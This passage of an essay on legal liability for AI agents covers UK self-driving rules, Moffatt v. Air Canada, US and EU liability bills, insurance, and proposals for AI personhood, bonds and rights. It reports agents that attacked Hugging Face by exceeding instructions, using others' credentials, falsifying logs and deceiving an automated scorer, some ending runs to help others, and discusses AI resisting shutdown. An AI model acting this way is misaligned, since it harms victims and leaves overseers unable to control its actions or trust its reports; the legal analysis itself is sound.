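The British scheme moves responsibility only if a company seeks authorisation. If a company instead sells a driver-assistance system and tells customers to supervise it, the customers are still the drivers and remain criminally liable for the driving. Elish quotes Elon Musk telling Tesla drivers in 2015 that the company's steering system did not allow them to abdicate responsibility, although he also said they could almost take their hands off the wheel. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. Prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony case of its kind, according to LAist.

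This gives companies a reason to keep a person nominally in charge, even when their system does nearly all the driving. Britain will restrict the terms companies can use to market automated vehicles from 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). That should make it harder to advertise a car as self-driving while stating in the manual that the customer is the driver, but it doesn't make anyone better at supervising the system.

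Software companies can do the same thing more easily. In Singapore's hypothetical case, company Y's terms left Alice responsible for her assistant agent. Under a law modelled on the British Act, the question would be whether the agent works safely without someone watching. If it does not, Y should not be able to sell it as an assistant that works while its customers sleep.

### What would transfer to software agents

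An authorisation like the British one needs a bounded task. A regulator could define the circumstances in which an invoice agent may work, such as one mailbox, a fixed list of suppliers and no access to the bank. It would struggle to do this for Alice's agent, which could click on anything. Elish asks how anyone could certify an "unbounded system". Restricting the agent to approved circumstances is a partial answer, but this is harder to enforce than for a car. Equipment can check whether a car has left its approved streets, but a location check would not have distinguished Alice's agent booking classes from it attacking a cloud provider, because it did both from the same computer.

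People also agree less about what counts as good work by an AI agent than about what counts as good driving. Millions of people drive, and courts regularly judge whether someone drove carefully. An agent that fixes software one day and negotiates with a supplier the next can't be compared with any single human profession. A regulator would have to set a standard for each task, and reconsider the agent's authorisation when the developer changed the underlying model.

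Insurance is another obstacle. Britain already required most drivers to insure against harm to others, so Parliament could extend existing insurers' duties to self-driving accidents. The wholesaler has no comparable duty to insure its payment agent. A rule that the insurer pays first would not help an agent's victims until the law also required insurance, and insurers would need enough experience of agents' failures to set premiums.

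Car crashes are also hard to miss. It was clear when and where Herzberg died and who owned the car, and the car had recorded what its sensors detected. Someone harmed by an agent may not notice until later or, like Hugging Face, may not know whose agent caused the harm. A public register of responsible companies would help only if victims could match an agent to its entry.

The rules for transition demands would transfer much more easily, because they concern how a machine hands a decision to a person. Suppose the wholesaler's payment agent detects that a supplier's account number has changed and asks the clerk to approve the payment. Under the British model, the request would have to be noticeable and give her enough time to phone the supplier. If she did not respond, a second alert would follow. If the time ran out, the agent would hold the payment. If it paid anyway, the company responsible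 for the agent would answer for that, not the clerk.

Such a fallback is often easier for software than for a car, which can create a new danger by stopping in traffic. For example, a supplier can usually wait another day for its money, and Alice's agent could have left the class unbooked.

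## Who pays when a software agent causes harm

Britain's rules for self-driving cars identify a company and an insurer that must pay. Few laws do this for AI agents that work in software, so courts apply older rules about careless statements, contracts, hacking and defective products. Under these rules, the deployer is usually the first to be held liable. Legislators are considering whether to make developers pay more, but some developers are writing contracts that limit their own liability.

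### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that bereaved travellers could get a reduced fare and could apply for it after travelling, "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". In fact the airline did not accept requests after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer stated. Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions, applied for the reduction within a week, and corresponded with the airline for months without getting it.

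The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ruled on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

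Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48. Rivers awarded the difference, C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

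Air Canada could have prevented the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own policy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody explained what had gone wrong. The award came 15 months after the flight. A year before the award, an employee had written that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, so the complaint may have done more than the award to change what later customers read.

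Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court. The facts also made it an easy case. Moffatt was a customer, whereas the cloud provider in Singapore's hypothetical case was a stranger to the company that sold the agent. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a company that produced clear terms might fare better.

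### Why the deployer is usually liable

American law would probably lead to a similar result, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was pursuing his own purposes, but a company cannot easily make that argument about an instrument.

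The same applies to contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a binding contract that no human has reviewed. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent clicks "I agree" on an order for a year's supply of boxes, the wholesaler is probably bound by the contract.

Liability for harm to outsiders is harder to settle. Some scholars would make companies liable for their AI agents as employers are for their employees. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this kind of liability applies only when the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence). The law treats an AI agent as an instrument, which has no legal duties to breach, so the victim usually has to show that the company itself was careless, for example by giving an agent broad access without reasonable safeguards.

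Victims can also try to hold the developer liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) emphasises that the court examined the product's design, including its addictive feedback loops and lack of age checks. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling AI hiring software acted as the employer's agent and so could be liable for discrimination. Both rulings let a case continue without deciding who should pay.

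### Hacking that no person intended

Intent is a further problem when an agent breaks into a computer. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets anyone sue who loses at least $5,000 as a result. State hacking laws also generally require intentional or knowing conduct. A company that did not know its agent was breaking into a server may have lacked the intent these laws require.

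Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. If a person had written that, it would be strong evidence of intent. But if an agent is only an instrument, it is far from clear that a court would treat its reasoning as OpenAI's knowledge. A claimant would be helped more by evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, particularly the June alert after which they let the test continue.

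Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI. In one, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws, arguing that the company cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to its published technical report, its slower development, and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

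Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. The suit relies on consumer protection law, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices, so Florida may not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. However, such an injunction would change OpenAI's conduct without reimbursing the companies its agents attacked.

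The Trump administration also wants to rely on existing law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that this would work better than new rules. But legal experts told her that existing law may not be strong enough, and that few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be. The policy depends on victims being able to win their claims.

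### Laws that would move the cost to developers

The European Union has gone furthest. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to new products from December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI, according to a column in SC Media. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the wholesaler could not use it to recover its €40,000. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims.

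US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the bill would extend federal hacking law. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking.

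OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so it would have trouble denying that it knew what they could do. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The test for operators is harder to apply. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes liability for users who deploy agents recklessly, which differs from liability for users whose agents behave recklessly. Alice, the user in Singapore's hypothetical case, told her agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. Her agent arguably acted recklessly even though she did not, so her liability might depend on which standard the final text adopts.

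The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November, and its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she published as a draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). These third parties include victims like Hugging Face, who have no contract with the developer.

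### Contracts that move it back

Developers can also change who pays through their contracts, without new legislation. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest agent developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

There is a reasonable argument for terms that leave losses with the customer. The customer chooses the agent's task and permissions, and often knows better than the developer what a mistake would cost. Customers who bear the losses have a reason to restrict the agent and should be willing to pay more for a safer one. If customers could easily compare safety, a developer would profit from making its agent safer even if it never paid for an accident.

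But customers can't easily compare it. The wholesaler can test an agent on a few hundred old invoices, but it can't inspect the model's training or find out how often the agent fails elsewhere. A small firm also has little power to negotiate. When it accepts responsibility for errors that only the developer could correct, the developer has little reason to correct them.

The terms also bind only the parties that accept them. Z, the cloud provider that Alice's agent broke into, could still sue the agent's seller, Y. Y's contract might require Alice to reimburse it, but she could not pay for a large data breach, so Y would probably still bear most of the cost.

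Some American proposals would limit these contracts. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would allow claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as a developer. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either, which matters when the deployer is a small firm with little money. An earlier Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, sets out separate liability for developers and deployers and has provisions on unconscionable limits to liability.

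### When liability makes prevention worthwhile

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate people for it. A company that compares costs will take a precaution that costs less than the expected liability it removes.

Suppose Y could pay $300,000 a year for a block that stops its agents from entering systems they have no permission to use. The block would cut the yearly chance of an agent causing $50 million of damage to outsiders from 2% to 0.5%. It would therefore prevent an average of 1.5% × $50 million, or $750,000, of damage a year, so society gains if Y installs it. Whether Y gains depends on how much of the damage Y would have to pay for.

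| Situation | What Y saves each year | Is the block worth $300,000 to Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Y pays for all the damage | $750,000 | Yes |
| Victims trace the damage to Y in one case out of four | $187,500 | No |
| Y has only $10 million to pay with | $150,000 | No |
| An insurer pays everything above $5 million and charges the same premium with or without the block | $75,000 | No |
| The same insurer lowers the premium by the claims that the block prevents | $750,000 | Yes |

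As the invented figures show, a company can face a large potential liability and still have too little reason to act. Low detection is a realistic problem for AI agents. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public library of software, to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents only later, and OpenAI says it is investigating. OpenAI has also notified dozens of other organisations about its agents' activity, and some of those organisations may not have known who was responsible.

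A court or legislature could compensate for low detection by raising the damages. If victims identify Y in one case out of four, making it pay four times the damage restores the full incentive. But that would be $200 million, and a company that has $10 million can't pay more than $10 million. Better detection avoids this problem. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but Eastland reports that it did not specify the consequences of not doing so. Developers have a reason to stay silent if disclosure mainly invites lawsuits, so the penalty for concealing an incident would have to exceed the liability that concealment avoids.

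### Strict liability and companies that offend again

The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, Y would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. American courts often explain reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, B < PL, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Here the block costs $300,000 and removes $750,000 of expected harm, so a court that knew these figures should find Y careless for leaving it out.

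Negligence can give Y a stronger incentive than strict liability. Without the block, Y's expected liability is 2% × $50 million, or $1 million. With the block, Y has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Installing the block therefore saves Y $1 million in expected liability, compared with $750,000 under strict liability. If victims traced the damage to Y in one case out of three, Y would install the block under negligence because it would save about $333,000, but would leave it out under strict liability because it would save only $250,000.

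That advantage disappears if the court can't recognise the missing precaution. Standards for AI agents are new, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how its agent works. Under strict liability, nobody outside Y has to identify what Y should have done. Strict liability also gives Y a reason to look for dangers that no court has considered, and to release fewer agents if it can't make them safe. This is close to the caution in unfamiliar situations that Phan values in people, except that a company exercises it. I think strict liability is therefore the better rule for break-ins and similar harm to strangers, who can't protect themselves by contract.

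Members of Singapore's working group objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. That is true after an accident, but a careful company has fewer accidents and so pays less over time. Their worry about open-ended liability is more serious, because a single claim could bankrupt a small developer. Capping damages would help the developer, but a $10 million cap has the same effect on Y as having only $10 million, so Y would no longer pay for the block.

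Phan presents evidence that fines often fail to deter the largest firms, but it is hard to infer from repeat offences alone that penalties do not work. A company with 100,000 employees has more opportunities to break the law than a company with ten, and companies that a penalty deterred do not appear in the records. A company may also offend again because the expected fine is smaller than the gain. If it expects to gain $5 million from a violation and to pay a $20 million fine one time in ten, the expected fine is only $2 million. This is a reason to increase the fine or the chance of detection rather than abandon liability.

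Knight Capital is a more troubling example because its managers never identified the risk. Higher damages might have made them look harder for it, but a required test or limit would have protected the firm even if they had not looked. Strict liability is therefore a poor substitute for rules that apply before an agent acts, though it can compensate victims when those rules fail.

Personal penalties would address a different weakness, which is that a company can treat a fine as a cost of business and may not have enough money to pay a large one. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of large AI companies face prison if they do not develop AI responsibly. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. But it is difficult to prove what an executive knew, and executives might respond to the threat of prison by making sure nobody tells them about problems.

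### What insurers can and cannot do

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the insurer takes account of the block. An insurer that does can act like a regulator by refusing to cover a company that lacks certain safeguards or charging it more. The SC Media columnist claims that insurers spread the use of multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, by making it a condition of cyber insurance. He wants them to also require limited permissions, monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions. An insurer could require the wholesaler to confirm every changed account number by telephone, and refuse to pay for a fraud if the wholesaler skipped the call.

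This depends on the insurer knowing which safeguards work. It can estimate the risk of ordinary fraud from many past claims, but it can't estimate the risk of a mass break-in by agents from a few recent incidents. Developers also replace their models often, so last year's claims may be of little use in predicting losses from this year's agent. An insurer that misjudges the risk may reward a safeguard that is easy to verify, such as a clerk's signature, over one that prevents more losses.

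Agents also create a risk of many losses at once. If a thousand companies use the same model and an update makes it accept forged invoices, they may all claim in the same month, whereas a fire in one house leaves most of an insurer's other customers unaffected. The insurer could respond by setting a low limit on each claim, charging a high premium, or excluding losses that AI agents cause.

When a policy excludes a harm, the deployer again has to pay for it from its own assets. That could encourage a wealthy company to be careful, but leave the victims of a poor one with nothing. Compulsory insurance would protect those victims better if the law also limited what insurers could exclude. Lawmakers would also have to decide who must buy it. A developer's policy could cover harm from flaws that affect all its customers, while a deployer's policy could cover harm from the permissions and instructions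 it chose.

### Dividing fault between companies

Even with a perfect insurance market, courts or companies would still have to decide how much of a loss each party caused. Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for this called Operational Agency. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

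Mukherjee and Chang would have a court examine the agent's design and records as evidence about the people behind it. They look for evidence of:

- *intent*, in the goals that people gave the agent through its training or instructions
- *foresight*, in the agent's predictions, such as a logged warning that an action might break the law
- *care*, in its safeguards, judged by Hand's formula and by whether a safer design was feasible.

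The court would place this evidence in a graph showing how the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer, the user and the AI systems influenced one another. It could then divide the blame among the people and companies, but could not assign any to the AI.

Under this approach, if the developer in the forged invoice case had trained the agent to finish as many payments as possible without interruption, that would count against the developer. If the finance manager had told the agent to pay every invoice within an hour, that would count against the wholesaler. If the agent had logged a warning about the changed account number, that would count against whoever received it and did nothing. Suppose a bank check costs €1,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of losing €40,000 from 10% to 2%. It would prevent an average of €3,200 in losses a year, so leaving it out was careless.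 The wholesaler could have bought the check, but the developer could have built it once for all its customers, which is a reason to give the developer a larger share of the loss.

The proposal makes good use of evidence that already exists in many systems, and it avoids the argument that nobody is responsible because the agent acted on its own. But Mukherjee and Chang oversimplify when they regard an agent's goals as the encoded will of its creators. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, which nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do. Their goal was good evidence of a flaw in training or testing, but not of what OpenAI wanted. When an agent has an unexpected goal, a court should ask whether the company took enough care rather than what it intended.

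Their account of foresight could also be too broad. They suggest that a developer who trains a model on documents describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. But a large model's training data describe almost every known risk, so this would make nearly everything foreseeable. A specific warning in the agent's log is much better evidence if the log is accurate, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs.

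Using warnings as evidence also gives a developer a reason to record fewer of them. A court could discourage this by treating missing records as a failure of care. If a company fails to produce evidence and has no good explanation, the court could also assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. Rivers did this in *Moffatt* when Air Canada, which was best placed to prove what the bereavement fare would have been, provided no evidence. He accepted the figure that Moffatt remembered from a telephone call.

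## Proposals for AI agents to bear consequences themselves

When an AI agent causes harm today, a person or company pays any fine or damages. The remaining possible replacement for human orchestration is an agent that would itself lose something if it caused harm, and would act more carefully to avoid that loss. Phan claims that no present system is capable of this. Several legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed ways to create such an agent, or to get some of the benefits without one.

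### Electronic persons

In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status that would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament listed this as a long-term possibility, after more conventional ones such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register linking each robot to its fund. It also stated that, for now, responsibility had to lie with a human.

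A legal person is anything that can have rights and duties under the law. Companies are legal persons, so a robot wouldn't have to be conscious to become one. But critics objected that people could use electronic persons to avoid liability. A company could give a robot risky work and very little money, and anyone the robot harmed would have a claim against a robot that couldn't pay.

Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. The Council was a separate legal person and ran up debts in its own name. When the price of tin collapsed, it became insolvent. Its creditors could not make the member states pay, because their contracts were with the Council.

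Electronic personhood combines *legal status*, which lets a court treat the agent as a defendant; *assets*, which let it pay; and a *disposition* to act differently because it might lose something. A legislature could give the wholesaler's payment agent legal status with one sentence in a statute, and the wholesaler could put €100,000 in an account in the agent's name, but the agent would be no more likely to question a changed account number. If legal status replaced the victims' claim against the company and the agent had no assets, victims would be worse off than now.

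### Suing an agent like a ship

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote or any other human right. They are most concerned about agents with no identifiable owner. For example, an agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies.

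The model for this is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can "arrest" the ship itself and sell it or its cargo to pay a claim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or software, or cancel a registration the agent needed to do business.

A simpler rule would require every agent to have a responsible owner. Leibo and colleagues reply that owners can die or hide, and can argue that they did not foresee what the agent would do. Strict liability would remove that defense, so the case for treating the agent as a defendant depends mainly on cases where the owner can't be found.

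The comparison with ships is weakest in those cases, though. Arresting a ship pressures an owner who wants it back, and the ship is worth a lot to a buyer. Nobody would come to court to recover an ownerless agent, and its software may be worth little if other copies exist. The victims might get only the money in the agent's account.

Leibo and colleagues expect sanctions to deter agents that have something to lose. They also want sanctions to remove faulty agents from operation and to provide feedback for correcting them, neither of which requires the agent to value anything.

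### Giving agents something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the fullest account of why a sanction should matter to an AI. The argument concerns future systems at least as capable as people, with goals that differ from their owners'. Under present law, such a system would be property that its owner could shut down or retrain at any time, so a threat of punishment would add little to what it already expected.

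Salib and Goldstein would give AI agents the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A court could then fine an AI that broke the law, or bar it from certain transactions, much as a lawyer can lose her licence. These penalties should deter the AI because money buys computing power, which it needs to pursue almost any goal. The AI must respond to incentives for the argument to work, but it need not be conscious.

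Their main aim is to prevent a violent conflict between humans and AI, which they analyse as a game. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

- If neither attacks, each gets 3,000.
- If both attack, each gets 1,000.
- If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and each get a payoff of 1,000, although both would have preferred peace. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

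Small contracts are enforceable, however. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every trade of goods or services. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. Peaceful trade is then the best choice for a side that expects the other to keep trading. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so rights make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

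This calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that discounting later trades would generally just require more trades. But if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is sufficient. Suppose there is a chance *p* after each trade that the relationship ends, for example because someone shuts the AI down. The expected number of trades is 1/*p*, so the expected gain is 3/*p*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06%.

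The payoffs are invented, but an ordinary fine has the same problem, because an agent that will probably be replaced next month has little reason to protect next year's earnings. Property rights would deter it much more if it also expected to keep running. The right to sue people who destroy an AI would help, but could conflict with the developer's need to retrain or switch off a faulty system.

Salib and Goldstein point out that companies already hold these rights although they aren't human. Phan argues that companies respond to penalties only because there are people behind them who can lose money, jobs or their freedom. An AI with a company's rights might have nobody in that position. Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on the AI's own goals making it respond to penalties, as shareholders and managers make a company respond. That is plausible for a system with lasting goals that money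 can advance, but much less so for an invoice agent that only completes its current task.

### Training an agent to obey, or punishing it

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a different source of motivation in *Law-Following AI* (2025). As Salib and Goldstein describe it, developers would train agents to be internally motivated to comply with the law. The agents would not have to own anything or fear a fine, but developers would have to show that the training worked.

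Such an agent would have helped in Singapore's hypothetical case, because the break-in was illegal whether or not Alice had given permission. It would have helped less with the forged invoice, because the payment agent did not recognise the fraud, and even a law-following agent can lack the facts it needs to comply.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examine criminal penalties for AI in *Punishing AI*. According to Phan, they draw on Asaro's argument that deterrence works only on a moral agent that can anticipate the sanction. By that standard, a conviction would deter an AI only if the AI could foresee it and had a reason to avoid it. Leibo and colleagues note that a sanction can also satisfy people's desire for justice after a harm. That would benefit the victims and the public, whatever its effect on the AI.

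### An agent that posts a bond

A bond is money set aside in advance to pay for harm. Leibo and colleagues trace the idea to Roman law, where a slave owner could set up a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. The researchers suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents, held in something like an escrow account, where a third party controls the money.

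Suppose the wholesaler hires another company, the operator, which charges 50 cents for each invoice its agent pays. The operator places a €100,000 bond in escrow. If the agent pays a forged invoice for €40,000, the wholesaler recovers the money from the bond without proving that anyone was careless. The operator must then top up the bond before the agent can continue.

The operator, which was best placed to prevent the payment, has lost €40,000 and has a good reason to make the agent check changed account numbers. The agent has lost nothing. Phan calls a system with a bond like this merely "pre-funded" for the damage it causes. The bond also pays out without any inquiry into what went wrong, so nobody has to explain the payment unless the contract requires the operator to investigate.

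The agent would lose something only if the bond came from money it could otherwise use. Suppose the law lets it keep 10 cents of each fee to spend on computing power for its own purposes. It would have to process 400,000 invoices to replace €40,000. An agent that wanted more computing power might become careful, or so careful that it refused every unusual payment, but one with no use for the money would behave as before.

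The bond may also be too small:

| What goes wrong | Total harm | The bond pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays one forged invoice | €40,000 | €40,000 | €0 |
| It pays several before anyone notices | €250,000 | €100,000 | €150,000 |
| 1,000 copies that share the bond each pay one | €40 million | €100,000 | €39.9 million |

If the bond caps the operator's liability, as the Roman fund did, the customers bear the unpaid part, and the operator has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond €100,000. The European Parliament also suggested limited liability for manufacturers and owners who contribute to a compensation fund. Without a cap, the customers can sue the operator for the unpaid part. A bond therefore works better as a guaranteed minimum than as a limit, especially for victims who never agreed to deal with the agent.

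### Copies and retraining

After a large loss, the operator could abandon the agent and register an identical one under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", a business set up to escape the debts of an old one. An agent can clone itself and acquire new credentials, whereas people can't easily change their bodies or relationships. Leibo and colleagues would therefore make identities non-transferable, record which agent created which, and perhaps put new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation. Other businesses would refuse to deal with an unregistered agent.

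These measures could make it harder for the operator to avoid paying, but they do less to make a sanction matter to the agent. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI's only goal is to discover prime numbers. Barring one copy from buying computing power would hardly hinder that goal if a thousand others continued the search. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise volunteered to end their own runs to help the rest. An effective sanction might have to cover every copy, including those that had served their customers well.

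Retraining can weaken the threat of a sanction. If the bond is tied to the agent's registration, it still compensates victims after the operator changes the model. But on Phan's view the retrained model is a different entity, so it inherits the loss without having made the mistake. The earlier model had little reason to protect money that only its successor would use. Retraining can still be the right response, because it may stop the agent from repeating the mistake.

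### Testing whether a penalty changes conduct

Salib and Goldstein's model assumes that an AI responds rationally to incentives, and researchers could test this on a particular agent. For example, they could give the payment agent a balance of €1,000, tell it that every forged invoice it pays will cost it €100, and count its mistakes. But if the agent made fewer mistakes, it might only be following a hint in the prompt to look for forgeries. A plain instruction to look for them might work equally well.

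A better experiment would compare at least three groups of agents. One would get the plain instruction, another the same instruction with a penalty charged to the agent's own balance, and a third the same instruction with a penalty charged to someone else's balance. If the penalty worked because the agent itself stood to lose, the second group should do better than the other two. Researchers could also vary the size of the penalty and the chance of detection.

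The next test would be of caution in new situations that the agent's instructions didn't mention, such as finding a password in an email or getting a real supplier's request to pay the same bill twice. An agent with the caution Phan values in doctors would stop and ask, and would do so more often when it had more to lose. If it avoided only the mistake named in the prompt, the penalty would have worked as an instruction and not as a general deterrent.

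Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a penalty for cheating and responded by trying to deceive the automated scorer. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how they would have behaved without expecting one. Still, researchers who counted only the violations they detected in an experiment could mistake agents that hid their violations for agents that obeyed the rules.

### Would a stake make agents more dangerous?

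As DeBardeleben warned, an agent with something to lose has a reason to hide its faults or resist being shut down. Salib and Goldstein reply that a capable AI with its own goals already has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve them if someone switches it off or gives it different goals. They cite tests in which existing models deceived people or concealed their aims when doing so served their goals.

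On this view, rights give the AI a lawful way to pursue its goals and a reason to obey the law. Fines can also be proportionate. An AI facing a small fine may do better to pay it and keep trading than to flee and lose everything, whereas one that expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein would support this by requiring the AI to disclose information to regulators, log its use of computing power and cooperate with monitoring.

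The reply is reasonable for a system that already has lasting goals. It does not suit the payment agent, because a developer would first have to give that agent a lasting interest in money solely so that someone could threaten to take the money away. This would create the motive for evasion that Salib and Goldstein assume already exists. An operator-funded bond, combined with a block on changed account numbers, would provide compensation and prevention without this risk.

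Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the further danger that an AI could use its rights to accumulate resources until it no longer needed to cooperate with people. They would forbid it from improving its own capabilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could give the AI, because the violation might not yet have harmed anyone.

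They still think it is safer to grant rights too early than too late, and they expect people to withdraw the rights if AI systems do something frightening. The possibility of withdrawal answers the worry that the decision would be irreversible, but it weakens the rest of the argument, because an AI has less reason to give up an attack in return for future trade if it expects people to cancel its rights after another AI misbehaves.

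### Foxes, wolves and agents without owners

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to categorize AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be accountable for them. They take the categories from the way medieval English law distinguished between animals. This approach avoids most questions about what an agent values.

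| Category | Risk | Accountable owner | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A New York City chatbot that gave businesses wrong legal advice | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Closer regulation, with the owner liable |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have modified | Mostly tolerated, but a malicious or extremely careless creator can be liable |
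| Wolf | High | No | A network of agents that earns money and creates more agents | Regulation to keep it away from anything dangerous |

Keeping a dangerous AI agent away from banks and hospitals protects people even if the threat of exclusion doesn't deter the agent. Similarly, when medieval England eliminated its wolves, the aim wasn't to deter other wolves. Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain don't necessarily want to eliminate ownerless AI, but the comparison shows that a measure can be useful without deterring anyone.

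Weinstock suggests that high-risk agents carry digital "dog tags" stating their identity, owner, capabilities and permissions. Tags help only if banks, cloud providers and other services refuse agents without valid ones. Even then, an agent might use someone else's tag, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials. If nobody can trace an agent to a person, he would hold the agent itself liable, much as the law does a corporation. Industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds could then pay the victims. The cost would fall on careful developers as well as careless ones unless those with better safeguards paid less.

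The agents in the Hugging Face attack were closer to escaped pit bulls than to wolves because they were OpenAI's, although Harvard Magazine presents the attack as a version of the wolf scenario. If losing control of an agent made it legally ownerless, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents badly. The company should stay liable after an escape, and an agent should count as ownerless only if a serious search finds nobody responsible.

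### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho passed the first such law, which forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, elements of the environment and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that stops government bodies from granting legal personhood to, or recognising it in, AI and many other things.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, published by the California Law Review, compares these laws with others that recognise embryos as legal persons. It draws on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, and finds that legislators used genetics as the test for personhood. That test has little to do with accountability, since a company can own property and pay damages without having genes.

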